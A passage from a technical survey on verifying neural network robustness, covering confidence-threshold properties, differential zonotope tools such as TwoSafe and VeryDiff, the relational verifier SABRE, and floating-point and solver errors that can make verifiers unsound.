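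The same counterexample rules out a proof at 0.828, the threshold the paper obtains by subtracting b. A likelier explanation is that the code compares σ̂(g), where g is the top gap, directly with the threshold. The code appears to omit ln(n − 1). An input with a true confidence above 0.999 has a top gap above 6.9, where σ̂ should already have levelled off at 1. A query with the unshifted threshold of 0.999 would then include every such input, so the certificate would be valid.

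### Searching for the lowest threshold

A single query checks the property at only one threshold. If the property holds at κ, it also holds at every higher threshold, so binary search can find the lowest threshold at which it holds. Athavale and colleagues start at 0.5 and stop if that query succeeds. Otherwise they try 0.75, then continue in the lower half after a proof and in the upper half after a counterexample, until they know the lowest threshold to the nearest 0.05. For German Credit, this gave a threshold of 0.75 in 45 seconds.

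Five thresholds are enough for this precision, since four halvings reduce an interval of width 0.5 to about 0.03. Each threshold requires one query per class. A timeout interrupts the search because it doesn't indicate which half contains the limit. With three or more classes, the search finds the limit for f̂, which the user must then convert into a threshold for f.

### Conditions that leading verifiers do not accept

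Marabou accepts almost any combination of linear conditions, but faster verifiers are more restrictive. Afzal and colleagues note that most of them work best when the output condition joins linear comparisons only with "and" or only with "or". Relaxed robustness needs both. For three classes and an image of class 1, a violation is

(z₂ ≥ z₁ + γ and z₂ ≥ z₃ + γ) or (z₃ ≥ z₁ + γ and z₃ ≥ z₂ + γ)

where γ = ln(κ/(1 − κ)) as before. This is the form used by Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, the first version of the work. The 2026 revision has a longer formula that is equivalent when γ is positive. It also adds confidence conditions to the grammar of permitted requirements, which previously contained only linear comparisons joined by "and" and "or".

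The grammar also covers properties without confidence thresholds. Top-k robustness requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same. If a network's two highest-scoring classes for a handwritten 7 are 7 and 9, an attack that only swaps their order does not violate top-2 robustness. A relaxed version requires the set to stay the same for at least one k up to a limit K. An affinity version also requires the classes in that set to belong to a group that the user considers similar.

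An input violates top-k robustness if some class outside the original top k overtakes one inside it. The printed formula also compares classes within the top k, so for k ≥ 2 almost every input would count as a violation. The paper gives the number of comparisons as k(n − k), which counts only pairs with one class inside the top k and one outside, so the extra comparisons must be a mistake.

A user could split a condition that mixes "and" with "or" into separate queries that use only "and". For the relaxed version with ten classes and K = 3, a violation requires one of 9 comparisons for k = 1, one of 16 for k = 2 and one of 21 for k = 3. This gives 9 · 16 · 21 = 3,024 queries. Afzal and colleagues instead add layers to the network that evaluate the whole condition, so the verifier only has to check the size of a single output.

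### Computing "and" and "or" with ReLUs

If every comparison has the form e ≤ 0, a sum of ReLUs is enough for a single "and":

y = ReLU(e₁) + … + ReLU(eₖ)

This sum is 0 exactly when all k comparisons hold. It is positive exactly when at least one eᵢ is positive, so it can also express "or". Elboher and colleagues used the same kind of sum to express robustness as a limit on one output.

Combining the two is harder because a small value means "true" for "and" but "false" for "or". Afzal and colleagues solve this by flipping values, replacing v with a constant minus v. The constants depend on a small positive number η, unrelated to the zonotope variables in earlier sections.

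| Part of the condition | Value | If the part is true |
|---|---|---|
| e ≤ 0 inside an "or" | e + η | value ≤ η |
| e ≤ 0 inside an "and" | η − e | value ≥ η |
| "and" of k parts with values vᵢ | sum of ReLU(η(1 + 1/k) − vᵢ) | value ≤ η |
| "or" of k parts with values vᵢ | sum of ReLU(2η − vᵢ) | value ≥ η |

The constants make the last two rows correct. If all parts of an "and" are true, every vᵢ is at least η, so each of the k terms is at most η/k and their sum is at most η. If some part of an "or" is true, that part's value is at most η, so its term is at least η.

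Take the relaxed robustness condition above with κ = 0.8, so γ ≈ 1.386, and η = 0.1. For the logits (0, 3, 0), class 2 leads both rivals by 3. In the first group, both comparisons have e = −3 + 1.386 = −1.614 and the value 1.714. The "and" subtracts each from 0.15 and applies the ReLU, which gives 0. The second group is false and has the value 5.87. The final "or" is therefore

ReLU(0.2 − 0) + ReLU(0.2 − 5.87) = 0.2

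This is above η, so the verifier reports a violation. For the logits (3, 0, 0), both groups have the value 5.87 and the output is 0.

### Soundness and slightly wrong counterexamples

Lemma 3 of the 2026 version relates the output to the condition. For a single comparison, the relation holds in both directions. For a compound condition, the lemma gives only one direction: a true "or" has an output of at least η, and a true "and" has an output of at most η.

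Let Z be the condition that describes a violation. If its outermost operation is "or", a true Z produces an output of at least η, so the verifier can rule out a violation by proving that the output stays below η for all permitted inputs. Soundness requires only this implication, not its converse. If the outermost operation is "and", the verifier must instead prove that the output stays above η.

The converse can fail. In the example, suppose class 2 leads class 3 by 3 but class 1 by only 1.346, which is 0.04 less than γ. The first group is false, but its value is 0.09, so the final output is 0.2 − 0.09 = 0.11. The verifier reports a violation although the condition is not quite met.

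Afzal and colleagues bound this error for an "or" of k groups, each with l comparisons. For some group, every comparison e ≤ 0 fails by at most

(2 − 1/k − 1/l) · η

which is always less than 2η. They recommend making η as small as possible without going below the solver's numerical precision, and they set it to 0.0001. A counterexample can then miss the linear condition by less than 0.0002, and they saw no such errors in their experiments. The undecided band from the linear approximation of confidence is a much larger source of error.

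The extra layers are small for most classifiers. Relaxed robustness with ten classes needs nine groups of nine comparisons, so the construction adds 81 ReLUs for the "and" parts and 9 for the "or". The number of added ReLUs grows with the square of the number of classes and would reach about a million for the thousand classes of ImageNet. The ImageNet queries in the experiments avoid this because each covers only one fixed wrong class.

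Agate, an entrant in the field's 2026 competition, also moves the property into the network. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines the network and the whole specification into a single model, then searches that model.

### Results on large networks

Afzal and colleagues took their networks and neighbourhoods from the competitions of 2021 to 2024. They had 458 base queries: 90 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 305 on CIFAR-10, 45 on German traffic signs and 18 on ImageNet. Varying the properties and thresholds brought the total to 8,870 benchmarks. The networks ranged from one with 512 ReLUs to an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

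They compared the encodings on the digit networks, since Marabou ran out of memory on many of the others. Marabou timed out less often with the added layers than with the condition written directly as constraints. α,β-CROWN with the added layers did better than Marabou with either encoding. But α,β-CROWN has no interface for entering such conditions directly, so only the Marabou results are evidence that the layers themselves speed up verification.

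For the top-k properties with k = 2, they give exact timeout rates for α,β-CROWN:

| Property | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 10% | 13.44% |
| Top-k | 8.48% | 41.32% |
| Relaxed top-k | 7.78% | 39.34% |
| Top-k with affinity groups | 3.33% | 37.38% |

The CIFAR-10 column shows that the layers can make a query harder to verify. Standard robustness implies relaxed top-k robustness, because an unchanged top class satisfies the case k = 1. Yet α,β-CROWN proved standard robustness for 72.13% of the queries and the weaker property for only 51.48%. A user can avoid this loss by running the standard query first and adding the layers only if that fails.

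For relaxed robustness, the digit queries had no timeouts at thresholds above 80%. This is a modest result, because the networks gave all the original digit images a confidence below 57%. A violation at a threshold of 80% would need a wrong answer with far more confidence than the networks gave any original image. The same low confidence made every digit query for strong robustness trivially true at first, so Afzal and colleagues repeated these queries with a lower threshold for the original image.

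On ImageNet, α,β-CROWN timed out on 11 of the 18 queries at every confidence threshold. Of the other seven, it proved standard robustness for six and found a counterexample for one. For the query with the counterexample, it timed out at thresholds of 60% and 80% but proved the confidence-based property at 90% and 95%.

In 42 of 45 queries on the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample at every threshold up to 98%. The other three queries timed out. One network correctly classified an 80 km/h speed-limit sign with 100% confidence. After a perturbation of at most 5/255, it classified the sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence, so a system that rejects uncertain answers would accept the error.

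The smoothness results are less reliable. Almost 99% of the digit queries failed, which Afzal and colleagues interpret as highly unsmooth behaviour, but the linear approximation alone can cause such failures. Two of the digit images in the paper have an original confidence of about 0.23. With a permitted change of 0.25, the confidence must stay below 0.48. The linear condition for this requires another class to have a higher logit than the original class, which is already false for the unperturbed images.

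### Whole input spaces and single neighbourhoods

The 2024 method covers all pairs of inputs, but Athavale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it could handle networks of up to 15 ReLUs, compared with 500 for their new tool. Afzal and colleagues' method handles networks with millions of ReLUs, but each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

Much of the difference in scale comes from the input region. In a small neighbourhood, many ReLUs are always on or always off, so the verifier can treat them as linear. Over a whole input space, most ReLUs can be in either state, and self-composition doubles the number of ReLUs.

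In principle, a user can combine the methods. The combined network would take x and a perturbation d as inputs, with each dᵢ between −εᵢ and εᵢ, and the second copy would receive x′ = x + d. The permitted inputs then form an ordinary box, and added layers can turn the condition on both copies into a limit on one output. This would let α,β-CROWN accept a global query but would not shrink the input space.

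Newer tools can read the query without such a construction. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0 can describe several networks, or several uses of the same network, in a single query. Some benchmarks in the 2026 competition were available only in this format, including one on monotonicity for the ACAS Xu networks, but all were in the extended track.

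## Analysing two perturbed inputs together

Self-composition turns two runs of a network into one run of a larger network. A verifier that over-approximates each copy separately loses much of the link between the two inputs. Differential verification keeps this link by also bounding the difference between the two runs at every layer. Teuber and colleagues developed a version to compare two networks on the same input, and Athavale and colleagues adapted it in June 2026 to compare two inputs to the same network.

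### What subtraction loses

Suppose two copies of the earlier network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), receive the same input. Their outputs are equal, so the true difference is 0. The zonotope analysis gives each copy the range [0, 2.5], and subtracting one range from the other allows any difference from −2.5 to 2.5.

Subtracting the zonotope expressions is better because the terms that describe the input cancel. But each copy has its own variable for the error at the undecided ReLU, and these two variables remain:

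0.25η₃ − 0.25η₃′

The difference can still be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. With the thicker ReLU band in Athavale and colleagues' example, it ranges from −1 to 1.

Using one error variable for both copies would fix this case, but it would be unsound in general because the two ReLUs can have different errors when their inputs differ.

### A third zonotope for the difference

Teuber and colleagues compute three zonotopes over the same variables. Two describe the two runs, and the third, the differential zonotope, describes the difference between corresponding neurons. The idea comes from ReluDiff, a 2020 tool by Paulsen, Wang and Wang that bounded such differences with symbolic intervals.

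Let v and v′ be the values of a neuron in the two runs, and let d = v − v′. If the two networks multiply these values by weights w₁ and w₂, the new difference is

w₁v − w₂v′ = w₁d + (w₁ − w₂)v′

For two runs of the same network, the second term is 0 and the biases cancel, so an affine layer applies its weights to the differences.

A ReLU can be off, on or undecided in each run, which gives nine cases:

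| First run | Second run | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | on | d |
| on | off | v |
| off | on | −v′ |
| undecided | off | ReLU(v) |
| off | undecided | −ReLU(v′) |
| undecided | on | d + max(0, −v) |
| on | undecided | d − max(0, −v′) |
| undecided | undecided | a value between 0 and d |

The first four cases are exact. The next two reuse the band that the ordinary analysis computed for the undecided ReLU. Only the last three need a new variable for the difference.

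The last row holds because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. If d ranges over [−a, a], the new difference is d/2 + (a/2)η, where η is a new variable. For each d, the range of this expression contains both 0 and d. If d is always 0, so is the new difference, which proves that the two copies in the example agree.

Now let the two inputs differ by up to 0.1 in each coordinate, and call these differences d₁ and d₂. The first neuron is always on, so it contributes d₁ + d₂. The second is undecided in both runs, and the difference between its inputs, d₁ − d₂, lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. Its contribution is (d₁ − d₂)/2 + 0.1η, so the outputs differ by

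1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.1η

This is at most 0.3 in size. The true maximum is 0.2.

To see what this means for a confidence threshold, suppose that the logit gap of a two-class model is this output minus 1. Both classes then occur, and the confidence never exceeds 0.731. A pair that violates the asymmetric property has a gap above γ = ln(κ/(1 − κ)) at x and a gap of at most 0 at x′, so the gap changes by more than γ. Any bound on the change therefore gives a certificate:

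| Method | Largest possible change in the gap | Asymmetric property proved for κ from |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate ranges | 2.5 | 0.925 |
| Subtracting expressions | 0.7 | 0.669 |
| Differential zonotope | 0.3 | 0.575 |
| True value | 0.2 | 0.550 |

The certificate in the first row is vacuous because no input reaches a confidence of 0.925. To violate the symmetric property, the gap would have to fall from above γ to below −γ, so a bound of 0.3 on the change in the gap proves the property for κ ≥ 0.538.

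### Why plain class equivalence gains nothing

Teuber and colleagues wanted to show that a network still behaves like the original after pruning, which removes neurons or weights to make it smaller. They considered three requirements. The first limits how far the outputs of the two networks may differ, but they point out that this does not guarantee that both networks assign the same class. The second requires both networks to assign the same class to every input. The third, which they proposed, requires this only for inputs where the original network has a confidence of at least κ.

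A differential zonotope helps with the first and third requirements but not with the second. Suppose that a logit gap differs by at most 0.3 between the networks. If the original network is only known to output class 1, its gap may be 0, so the pruned network's gap may be −0.3 and its class may change. If the original network outputs class 1 with a confidence of at least 0.9, its gap is at least 2.197, so the pruned network's gap is at least 1.897 and it also outputs class 1. The bound on the difference is useful only when the condition on one run is stricter than what must be proved about the other. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general, whatever kind of set represents the difference.

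They tested this by running their tool, VeryDiff, with and without the third zonotope:

| Requirement | Networks | Proofs with third zonotope | Proofs without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs | Digits, pruned | 352 | 23 |
| Same class | Digits, pruned | 885 | 895 |
| Same class | Digits, pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Same class if confident | Particles, pruned and retrained | 77 | 73 |
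| Same class if confident | Rice varieties, pruned | 236 | 200 |
| Same class if confident | Rice varieties, pruned and retrained | 347 | 339 |

For plain class equivalence, the extra computation only slows the tool down, leaving it less time to split the input region.

For the particle networks, the third zonotope adds few proofs, but it made some proofs up to 677 times faster at κ = 0.99. In one case, VeryDiff used it to prove equivalence at κ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without it, VeryDiff timed out after ten minutes, having certified only 19% of the input space with four times as many splits.

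The advantage shrinks as κ approaches 1, where fewer inputs remain to be checked. VeryDiff proved three particle queries only when it ran without the third zonotope, and all three had κ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. As κ approaches 0.5, the requirement turns into plain class equivalence, so Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the method helps most somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. It also helps less when the networks differ a lot in their weights or have more layers.

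VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 particle queries, so no proof existed for those. This is unsurprising because pruning had reduced the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to as low as 33%. In just 10 queries, it found only spurious counterexamples caused by the logit-gap condition. Replacing softmax with that condition was therefore rarely the main obstacle to a proof for these five-class networks.

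α,β-CROWN proved only 18 of the particle queries, and on the queries that both tools proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5. But all tools ran on a single processor thread, and α,β-CROWN normally benefits from a graphics processor. It was also better at finding counterexamples in the tests on similar outputs.

### Encoding exactly the allowed pairs

When two networks receive the same input, their difference starts at 0. Global robustness instead needs three starting zonotopes that describe all pairs of inputs within ε of each other. Athavale and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. The table lists the encodings they reject, followed by the one they use:

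| First input x | Second input x′ | Difference x − x′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5η₁ | 0.5 + 0.5η₁ | 0.1η₂ | unsound |
| 0.5 + 0.5η₁ | 0.5 + 0.5η₂ | 0.5η₁ − 0.5η₂ | imprecise |
| 0.5 + 0.5η₁ | 0.5 + 0.5η₂ | 0.1η₃ | imprecise |
| 0.5 + 0.5η₁ | 0.5 + 0.5η₁ + 0.1η₂ | −0.1η₂ | imprecise |
| 0.5 + 0.4η₁ | 0.5 + 0.4η₁ + 0.1η₂ | −0.1η₂ | unsound |
| 0.5 + 0.45η₁ + 0.05η₂ | 0.5 + 0.45η₁ + 0.05η₃ | 0.05η₂ − 0.05η₃ | exact |

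If both inputs have the same expression, x and x′ are always equal. The third column allows differences of up to 0.1, but a pair counts only if all three expressions agree, so the analysis skips pairs such as (0, 0.1).

Giving each input its own variable covers every allowed pair, but it also admits the pair (0, 1), whose difference is ten times the allowed maximum. A linear program can exclude such pairs at the end, but by then the ReLU bands are much too wide.

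Giving the difference d its own variable limits it to 0.1 from the start, but the analysis does not link this variable to the inputs as it moves through the layers. The rule for an undecided ReLU paired with one that is on combines d with a multiple of the first value, x. For d − 0.5x, this encoding gives the range [−0.6, 0.1], but the true range is [−0.55, 0.05].

Adding an extra variable to the second input keeps the inputs close together but lets x′ range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report a violation at an input that does not exist. Shrinking the common part avoids this but restricts x to [0.1, 0.9], so the analysis misses pairs near the edges.

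The last row is a differential halo zonotope. Its first variable, which Athavale and colleagues call primary, moves both inputs together. The other two are secondary, and each moves one input by up to ε/2. For an input range [l, u] with centre c and half-width r, the encoding is

x = c + (r − ε/2)η₁ + (ε/2)η₂

x′ = c + (r − ε/2)η₁ + (ε/2)η₃

The difference is (ε/2)η₂ − (ε/2)η₃. This assumes ε is smaller than u − l, since otherwise every pair in the range is allowed.

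Athavale and colleagues prove that the encoding contains a pair exactly when both inputs lie in [l, u] and differ by at most ε, a result they also checked with the proof assistant Isabelle. Every pair in the encoding meets these conditions because the ranges of the expressions limit both inputs to within r of c and their difference to at most ε/2 + ε/2.

For the other direction, take any allowed pair and let p be its midpoint. Both inputs are within ε/2 of p. If p is closer than ε/2 to an edge of the range, move it inwards until it is exactly ε/2 away. Both inputs are still within ε/2 of p, because neither lies beyond the edge. The primary variable can then be set so that the common part is at p, and the secondary variables so that each input has its original value.

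For the pair (0.02, 0.03), the midpoint 0.025 is too close to the edge at 0, so p becomes 0.05. Setting η₁ = −1, η₂ = −0.6 and η₃ = −0.4 gives exactly 0.02 and 0.03. The encoding also gives the true range [−0.55, 0.05] for d − 0.5x.

Each input feature gets its own three variables, so a network with 561 inputs starts with 1,683 of them.

### One linear program for each pair of classes

After the last layer, the three zonotopes describe the logits of both runs and the differences between them. For every two different classes j and k, TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues built on VeryDiff, asks whether some values of the variables between −1 and 1 satisfy these conditions:

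1. In the first run, logit j exceeds every other logit by at least γ₁ = ln(κ₁/(1 − κ₁)).
2. In the second run, logit k exceeds every other logit by at least γ₂ = ln(κ₂/(1 − κ₂)).
3. The differential zonotope equals the first run's logits minus the second run's.

All three are linear, so this is a linear program. A network with n classes needs up to n(n − 1) such programs, or 20 for five classes.

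The third condition links the two runs. In the small example, the first two conditions alone would let the two ReLU errors vary independently, so the outputs could differ by 0.7. The third condition limits this difference to at most 0.3.

The second threshold, κ₂, determines which property the program checks. It equals κ₁ for the symmetric property and 0.5 for the asymmetric one. When κ₂ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0, so class k only has to score at least as high as every other class.

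If none of the programs has a solution, the network is safe for all pairs in the starting zonotope. To prove this, suppose a pair violates the property, with class j in the first run and class k in the second. Because the zonotopes are sound, some values of the variables produce the true logits of both runs and their true difference. The logits meet the first two conditions because confidence above a threshold requires the logit gaps they specify, and the third holds by subtraction. These values therefore solve the program for j and k, which contradicts the assumption.

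The published proof justifies the soundness of the zonotopes with a theorem by Teuber and colleagues, which assumes that both runs start from the same input. Their induction step works for any pair that the three zonotopes contain, so the proof only needs a new base case, which the exact encoding provides.

If a program has a solution, TwoSafe runs the original network on the corresponding pair of inputs. If the pair violates the property, TwoSafe stops searching. Otherwise, it splits the zonotope and tries again, reusing its results for the class pairs it has already ruled out.

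### Splitting without losing pairs

A verifier for a single input can split the input's range [0, 1] at 0.5 and check each half separately. Doing this for pairs is unsound if both inputs must lie in the same half, because neither check covers a pair such as (0.48, 0.53). The verifier could also check pairs whose inputs lie in different halves, but every further split would add more combinations to check.

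TwoSafe instead splits the range of a variable. Each value of η₁ lies in [−1, 0] or [0, 1], so every pair belongs to at least one of the two cases. The tool halves the variable's coefficient and shifts the centre to return each case to the standard form. In the example, splitting the primary variable gives common parts of 0.275 + 0.225η₁ and 0.725 + 0.225η₁. Adding the secondary variables gives input ranges of [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1].

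The pair (0.48, 0.53) has midpoint 0.505, so it belongs to the upper part. The ranges overlap by ε, so the two inputs can lie on opposite sides of 0.5. The same argument works for the secondary variables, and splitting one of them can reduce the overlap.

TwoSafe chooses a variable by estimating how strongly each one affects the outputs, both directly and through undecided ReLUs. It rescales these estimates because primary variables usually have much larger coefficients than secondary ones.

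The final theorem depends on a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after each round. TwoSafe keeps a queue of zonotopes it has not yet settled. The invariant is that every allowed pair lies either in a queued zonotope or in one the tool has already proved safe.

The queue starts with the full encoding, which covers every allowed pair. When the tool proves a zonotope safe, its pairs move from the queue to the set of pairs proved safe. When the tool splits a zonotope, the two parts together cover the original. If the queue becomes empty, every allowed pair must therefore lie in a zonotope that the tool has proved safe.

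The theorem does not guarantee that the queue ever becomes empty. If time runs out first, TwoSafe returns "unknown".

### Results on four networks

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks:

| Network | Task | Inputs | ReLUs | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Predict who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| LHC | Classify particles | 16 | 80 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 5 | 300 | 5 |
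| HAR | Recognise activities such as walking from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 6 |

Each proof covers every pair of inputs in a large box. For HAR, the box is the whole normalised input space. For ACAS Xu, it is a smaller region, in which three of the five inputs vary by less than 0.1.

The next table gives TwoSafe's results for each confidence threshold. A time alone means the tool proved the property, and a dash means no test was run. The limits were two hours and 32 GB of memory.

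| Network and ε | Property | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.8 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 0.001 | Asymmetric | 1.34 s | – | – | – | – |
| Law, 0.001 | Symmetric | 2.02 s | – | – | – | – |
| Law, 0.1 | Asymmetric | 1.45 s | – | – | – | – |
| Law, 0.1 | Symmetric | 1.99 s | – | – | – | – |
| LHC, 0.001 | Asymmetric | timeout | timeout | timeout | 0.70 s | 2.35 s |
| LHC, 0.001 | Symmetric | timeout | timeout | 58.35 s | 37.90 s | 5.40 s |
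| ACAS Xu, 0.001 | Asymmetric | timeout | 6,742 s | – | – | 182 s |
| ACAS Xu, 0.001 | Symmetric | 6,914 s | 6,355 s | – | – | 146 s |
| HAR, 0.001 | Asymmetric | 1.40 s | 1.39 s | 1.43 s | 1.40 s | 2.36 s |
| HAR, 0.001 | Symmetric | 11.05 s | 12.44 s | 10.48 s | 9.85 s | 6.25 s |
| HAR, 0.01 | Asymmetric | out of memory | out of memory | timeout | timeout | 2.50 s |
| HAR, 0.01 | Symmetric | counterexample, 11.32 s | timeout | timeout | 10.75 s | 7.24 s |

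The 2024 method proved only the Law queries. It ran out of memory every time on HAR and timed out on all three asymmetric ACAS Xu queries.

On LHC, the 2024 method reported counterexamples to both properties at the four lower thresholds. Athavale and colleagues mark all eight as spurious. TwoSafe proved the property in three of these cases and timed out in the other five, so the network may still violate the property there.

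Higher thresholds usually make a proof easier because fewer pairs meet the condition. On ACAS Xu, the symmetric property took 168,798 splits at κ = 0.6 but only 2,838 at 0.99. The HAR proofs needed no splits, despite the network's 561 inputs. However, that network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier, so networks of the same size trained without it may take longer.

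The symmetric property is weaker, but proving it often took longer. On LHC at κ = 0.9, TwoSafe took 0.70 seconds for the asymmetric property and 37.90 seconds for the symmetric one. Since the asymmetric property implies the symmetric one, a user who only needs the symmetric property may save time by trying the asymmetric one first. By the midpoint argument, an asymmetric proof at ε = 0.001 also proves the symmetric property at ε = 0.002.

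The implication also settles the asymmetric property for HAR with ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.6, on which TwoSafe ran out of memory. TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric property at the same settings. Both inputs in that counterexample have a confidence above 0.6 and their classes differ, so the pair also violates the asymmetric property.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the halo zonotopes. TwoSafe also differs from the 2024 method in its softmax condition and search, and Athavale and colleagues did not test TwoSafe without the third zonotope.

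### Splitting on the difference between two neurons

TwoSafe splits only the variables that describe the inputs. SABRE, the tool presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), instead splits on differences inside the network. It treats the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs as an additional "relational neuron". When the bounds are too loose, it considers separately the cases where this difference before the ReLU is at most 0 and at least 0.

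In the small network, one such split removes all the imprecision. If d₁ ≥ d₂, the second neuron contributes between 0 and d₁ − d₂, so the output difference is between d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁. If d₁ ≤ d₂, the output difference is between 2d₁ and d₁ + d₂. In both cases its absolute value is at most 0.2, which is the true maximum.

However, the method is incomplete in general, because even when the sign of d is known, the difference after the ReLU can still be anything between 0 and d, and splitting the same difference again at 0 does not help. SABRE chooses the next split by using the dual of its linear program to estimate how much each candidate would tighten the final bound.

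Fukuda and colleagues verify a different property from the one in TwoSafe. A chosen output must differ by no more than a fixed amount between any two inputs within ε of each other. The property doesn't involve classes, and it applies regardless of the network's confidence. This suits a controller whose commands should not change abruptly, such as the cruise control system they mention.

A user could still derive a confidence certificate from it by adding the logit gaps as outputs. If no gap between two classes ever changes by more than m, every input with a confidence above 1/(1 + exp(−m)) keeps its class, because the gaps between its top class and the others start above m and so stay above 0. But this condition is stricter than robustness. A gap that falls from 10 to 5 is harmless, yet it forces m to be at least 5 and raises the threshold to at least 0.993.

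SABRE first runs RaVeN, an existing verifier that bounds the differences without splitting, and then works on the queries that RaVeN leaves open. Fukuda and colleagues compared it with two variants that split individual neurons:

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by the two variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 and 9 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 and 27 |
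| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 and 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 and 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 and 23 |

The largest of these networks has 9,518 neurons, far more than the HAR network. But for the image networks, both inputs must lie close to one image. On the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, each input is within 12/256 of that image and the two are at most 3/256 apart, so these proofs cover a much smaller region than TwoSafe's.

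On CIFAR-10, splitting individual neurons worked better overall, but the result depends on ε. At 1/256, SABRE added 5 solved queries and each variant added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and each variant added 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that when the inputs are very close, the differences are already small, so splitting them gains little. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more undecided ReLUs than the other convolutional networks, which makes each split less useful.

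## Rounding errors, solver bugs and machine-checked proofs

The soundness theorems in the previous sections assume that arithmetic on real numbers is exact, that the solver answers correctly, that the verifier's code does what the paper describes, and that the network in the file is the one people use. If any of these assumptions fails, a "safe" verdict can be wrong even though the theorem is true.

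Errors matter most in "safe" verdicts. TwoSafe tests each candidate counterexample on the real network, but when Gurobi, its linear-programming solver, reports that no solution exists, TwoSafe accepts that result without further checks.

### A margin that disappears

Most software runs networks with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision has 24 binary digits, so neighbouring numbers near 100 are about 0.0000076 apart. If the exact logits for classes 1 and 2 are 100.000002 and 100, class 1 has the higher logit, but in single precision both round to 100 and the classes tie.

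Large intermediate values can wipe out much larger margins. Suppose the last layer of a two-class network computes the logit gap as

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5

The exact gap is 0.5, so the correct output is class 1 with a confidence of 0.622. In single precision, the next number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218, so a program that adds from left to right rounds away the 1, gets a gap of −0.5 and outputs class 2. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives the correct 0.5. Programs on graphics processors often change the order of addition to run faster, so the same network can give different answers on different machines.

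### When the computed confidence is exactly 1

In exact arithmetic, confidence is always below 1. A program that computes 1/(1 + exp(−g)) for a two-class gap g in single precision returns exactly 1 once g reaches about 16.64, because exp(−g) is then so small that the denominator rounds to 1. In double precision this happens at about 36.74.

This can make a certificate appear to cover an input it does not cover. A threshold of κ = 1 − 10⁻⁹ requires a gap above 20.7. An input with a gap of 17 has a true confidence of about 1 − 4 · 10⁻⁸, which is below κ. If the program computes the confidence in single precision and compares it with a κ stored in double precision, it gets 1, which exceeds κ, and treats the input as confident. Comparing the gap with γ = ln(κ/(1 − κ)) avoids the problem.

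The textbook softmax formula can also fail completely. For the logits (102, 100.5, 100) from the first section, all three exponentials exceed the largest single-precision number, about 3.4 · 10³⁸, so the program divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". Subtracting the largest logit from all three before exponentiating prevents this.

### The exact network and the deployed one

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier computes bounds that contain the network's exact output, while a practically sound verifier's bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic gives only theoretical soundness, unless the deployed program also uses exact arithmetic.

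To test verifiers, researchers altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on numerical precision or the order of addition. One altered network was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of these images as robust. Every configuration failed on at least two of the altered networks.

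One of those two networks never failed in any of the eight software and hardware environments tested, so its failure is a theoretical possibility. The experiment also assumes an attacker who designs the weights, so it does not measure how often rounding changes the predicted class in ordinary networks. The experiment matters most to someone certifying a network from an untrusted supplier.

### Measuring wrong verdicts

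Wrong proofs are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs of every query in a vision transformer benchmark. No other entrant had a counterexample to any of the queries, and the proofs were only later found to be unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this by planting counterexamples. They train small networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a narrow margin while resisting attacks elsewhere, then keep only the counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. Any proof of robustness for a query containing one of these counterexamples is false.

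In one test of four verifiers, three gave false proofs. When splitting neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs for all nine queries on a network with an average-pooling layer. When splitting inputs, α,β-CROWN gave six false proofs and NeuralSAT gave three. Both tools use the library auto_LiRPA, which treated pooling windows as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on three other networks. The cause is unknown, but it may be a problem in how Marabou interacts with Gurobi.

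The pooling bug also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. Passing the benchmark is weak evidence too, since a tool that always returns "unknown" would pass.

VNN-COMP adopted SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every query in the benchmark that year had a counterexample, so an "unsat" answer probably meant a bug. The 2026 version also contains queries for which several tools received credit for "unsat", so entrants can no longer assume that every query has a counterexample.

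In 2026, eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track:

| Tool | Correct answers | Penalties | Main source of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
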